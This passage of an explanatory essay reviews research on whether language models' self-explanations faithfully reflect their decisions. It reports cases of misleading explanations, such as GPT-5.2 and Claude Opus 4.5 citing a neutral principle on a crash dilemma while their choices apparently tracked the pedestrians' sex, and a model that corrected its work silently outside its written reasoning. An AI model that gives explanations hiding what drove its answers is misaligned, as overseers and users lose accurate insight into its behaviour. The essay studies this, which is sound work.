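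Suppose a model classifies a patient as having heart disease and explains why. The researchers find a similar patient in the same dataset, perhaps one who differs only in age. A second model, the predictor, receives the first model's original answer and predicts what the first model will answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If age was decisive, a faithful explanation should mention it and help the predictor get the answer right.

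Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The predictor was wrong 30% of the time, and the explanations removed three tenths of those errors. Dividing by the original error rate makes it fairer to compare a model that was already easy to predict with one that wasn't.

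They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs, and the two questions in a pair usually differed in at most two details. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. Plain accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

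Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

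The men died both times, so the sex of the pedestrians seems to have mattered more than the principle. One pair of answers could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Explanations also helped least on moral dilemmas in general, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on the diabetes questions.

When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were linked to more misleading explanations, while changes in race, sex and age made little difference. These results don't support the conclusion that models hide their prejudices. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures arose because models had difficulty expressing how they used the details most relevant to the task.

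### What better predictions can show

A convincing argument for an answer might help a predictor even if its writer knew nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

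The advantage is consistent but small. In each family, the substitutes provided roughly nine tenths of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the workings of the model they were explaining. Most of the benefit could therefore come from a good justification. Different models may weigh similar factors, in which case the reasons one model gives for another's answer will often be correct.

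The predictors were also models, which may use explanations differently from people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the categories. A model that always chose the correct category would have scored 50%, because the researchers had made sure the classifiers were wrong on half of the test items. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

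Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this problem by subtracting the accuracy that predictors achieve without an explanation. But a small gain is still ambiguous, since the explanation may have contained little information or the predictor may have made little use of it. The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the weaker of two model predictors gained about twice as much from explanations as the stronger one. Explanations also helped people in that study.

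A more basic limit is that an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the mechanism behind it. Someone who believed Claude's schoolbook account of addition would correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38, and to any other sum it gets right, even though the account describes the wrong procedure. This might not matter to an auditor at the invented bank, who mainly wants to know whether changing the postcode changes the decision, but it would matter to an engineer trying to work out why the model makes a particular kind of mistake.

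Results from similar data can look much worse when researchers ask a different question. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared the rules a model claimed to follow with the patterns in the data and found that they didn't match in 14 of 20 tasks. Some of those rules could still be faithful explanations of how the model made its predictions, because in some tasks the predictions didn't match the data either.

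### Whether models can explain themselves at all

Liao and Vaughan say that self-explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. Sarkar (2024), of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, goes further in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Sarkar cites their roadmap as having noted the problem, but thinks the reason for it needs to be spelled out. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text. If it has no information about its internal activity during the first run, the new text can't reflect that activity. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

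The argument depends on that "if". The same network processes the same question when it writes the explanation, so whatever influenced the answer could influence the explanation too. The advantage of self-explanations over substitutes suggests that this sometimes happens. Mayne and colleagues interpret that advantage as privileged self-knowledge. A more modest interpretation is that a model asked to justify an answer tends to mention the things it usually gives weight to, which it could do without any record of how it produced the answer. Sarkar could then be right that models don't inspect their own workings, but wrong to conclude that their explanations carry no information about those workings.

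In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Fazl Barez and colleagues give a different reason for doubt. A language model does many things in parallel, so a chain of thought, which is a single sequence of steps, will usually leave something out. They also describe models that correct their mistakes silently. One model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change, so some of the work that produced the answer must have happened outside the written steps.

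Barez and colleagues leave open whether better methods can close the gap. They want researchers to keep using chains of thought for communication, but to verify them before treating them as explanations of the model. Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind co-wrote both their paper and Mayne and colleagues' positive case. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, because an explanation can help people predict a model and still be too incomplete to trust without checking.

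Siegel was also part of a team that tried to train models to explain themselves more faithfully (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). The team inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They then rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changed the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the secrecy.

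Training on human judgements has the problem that people can't tell which explanation is faithful. This method avoids that problem because the reward comes from an experiment on the model itself. Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation started near zero and, for inserted words, rose to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3 8B, two fairly small models. If a model mentioned half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that it correctly mentioned or omitted them about 77% of the time.

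For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61. It gives the same figures for another training method, which taught models to detect influences but not to mention them, so one pair may be an error. The improvement carried over to new datasets but mostly not from one type of insertion to the other. Llama reached 0.18 on hints after training only on inserted words, but Qwen did not show the same effect.

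The gains may also be partly an artefact. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered by testing the models before training, and didn't update the labels as training changed the models. A model could score better because its decisions had moved towards the old labels. Even so, the results count against the idea that faithful self-explanation is impossible in principle. They fit better with Liao and Vaughan's view that it is a research goal that models may reach by writing better explanations themselves.

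### How much faithfulness is enough

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it reflects the model's decision process and its reasoning is sound, so an accurate report of a bad argument would not qualify. This is stricter than Liao and Vaughan's requirement, and it would exclude some of the explanations most useful for finding faults. But Barez and colleagues accept an account that omits some internal steps if it gives enough insight for the task, which is close to Liao and Vaughan's position that how much is required depends on the use.

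Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because they think current tests are poorly suited to them. Many tests assume that a model will treat similar inputs similarly, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. Tests that delete the supposedly important words may not work either, since models sometimes still predict a text's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment has been removed. Models can also give inconsistent answers to the same prompt, a problem the roadmap mentions too.

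Mayne and colleagues' method addresses some of these objections. Most of their altered questions describe real cases, so the questions are less likely than a text with missing words to confuse a model. Mayne and colleagues also estimated how much inconsistent answers limited the results. For Qwen3 32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

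None of this gives a threshold for how faithful explanations need to be. A 30% gain could help someone choose between two chatbots without helping someone decide whether to let one screen patients. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Liao and Vaughan would also want to know who receives the misleading explanations and what happens when those people act on them.

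### Who has to benefit

Mayne and colleagues focus mainly on overseeing AI systems, and an explanation passes their test if it helps a model make predictions. Liao and Vaughan also require that the person receiving it can understand it and use it for their own goal. A long explanation full of medical codes might help a model make predictions even if a patient couldn't understand it.

Sarkar is closer to Liao here, though he makes a stronger claim about faithfulness. He argues that users mostly want help with a decision. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the network that wrote it would probably confuse them. He suggests that when users ask for an explanation, chatbots should state that they can't explain their own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted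 fewer wrong answers when they saw both sides, which gives some support to offering these arguments. The statement that chatbots can't explain themselves would be too sweeping if self-explanations do help people predict what a model will do.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also want explanations that people can act on. They suggest using language models to put the results of more faithful methods into plain language, or to give a doctor arguments to weigh before making a diagnosis. They say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but their second proposal shows that this is too broad. A doctor can check an argument against the patient's records without knowing whether it influenced the model, although a refused loan applicant has no similar way to check an explanation.

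Even a true reason may not help the applicant. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations that language models wrote for decisions made by fixed rules, such as those for public housing in the United States. One family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to exclude them. The model's explanation correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would be refused again because of the home.

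The rules made the decisions and the model only described them, so these were not self-explanations. Because the correct reasons were known, the result is especially relevant to Liao's third requirement, usefulness. Among 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37% were ones where the person could not reverse the decision by changing what the explanation cited. The strongest models did much better, usually citing enough for such a change to work.

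Giving one clear reason, as people often do, makes an explanation easier to understand, but it can leave the family with bad advice. A follow-up question might help, and Liao and Vaughan want researchers to explore interactive explanations. When Arunkumar asked for every rule that had caused a refusal, the explanations improved for every openly available model that had room to improve. Anyone can check whether such a list is complete by comparing it with the housing rules. The invented bank's applicant could also ask the bank's model for every reason, but she couldn't check the answer because she would have no rulebook that listed her postcode.
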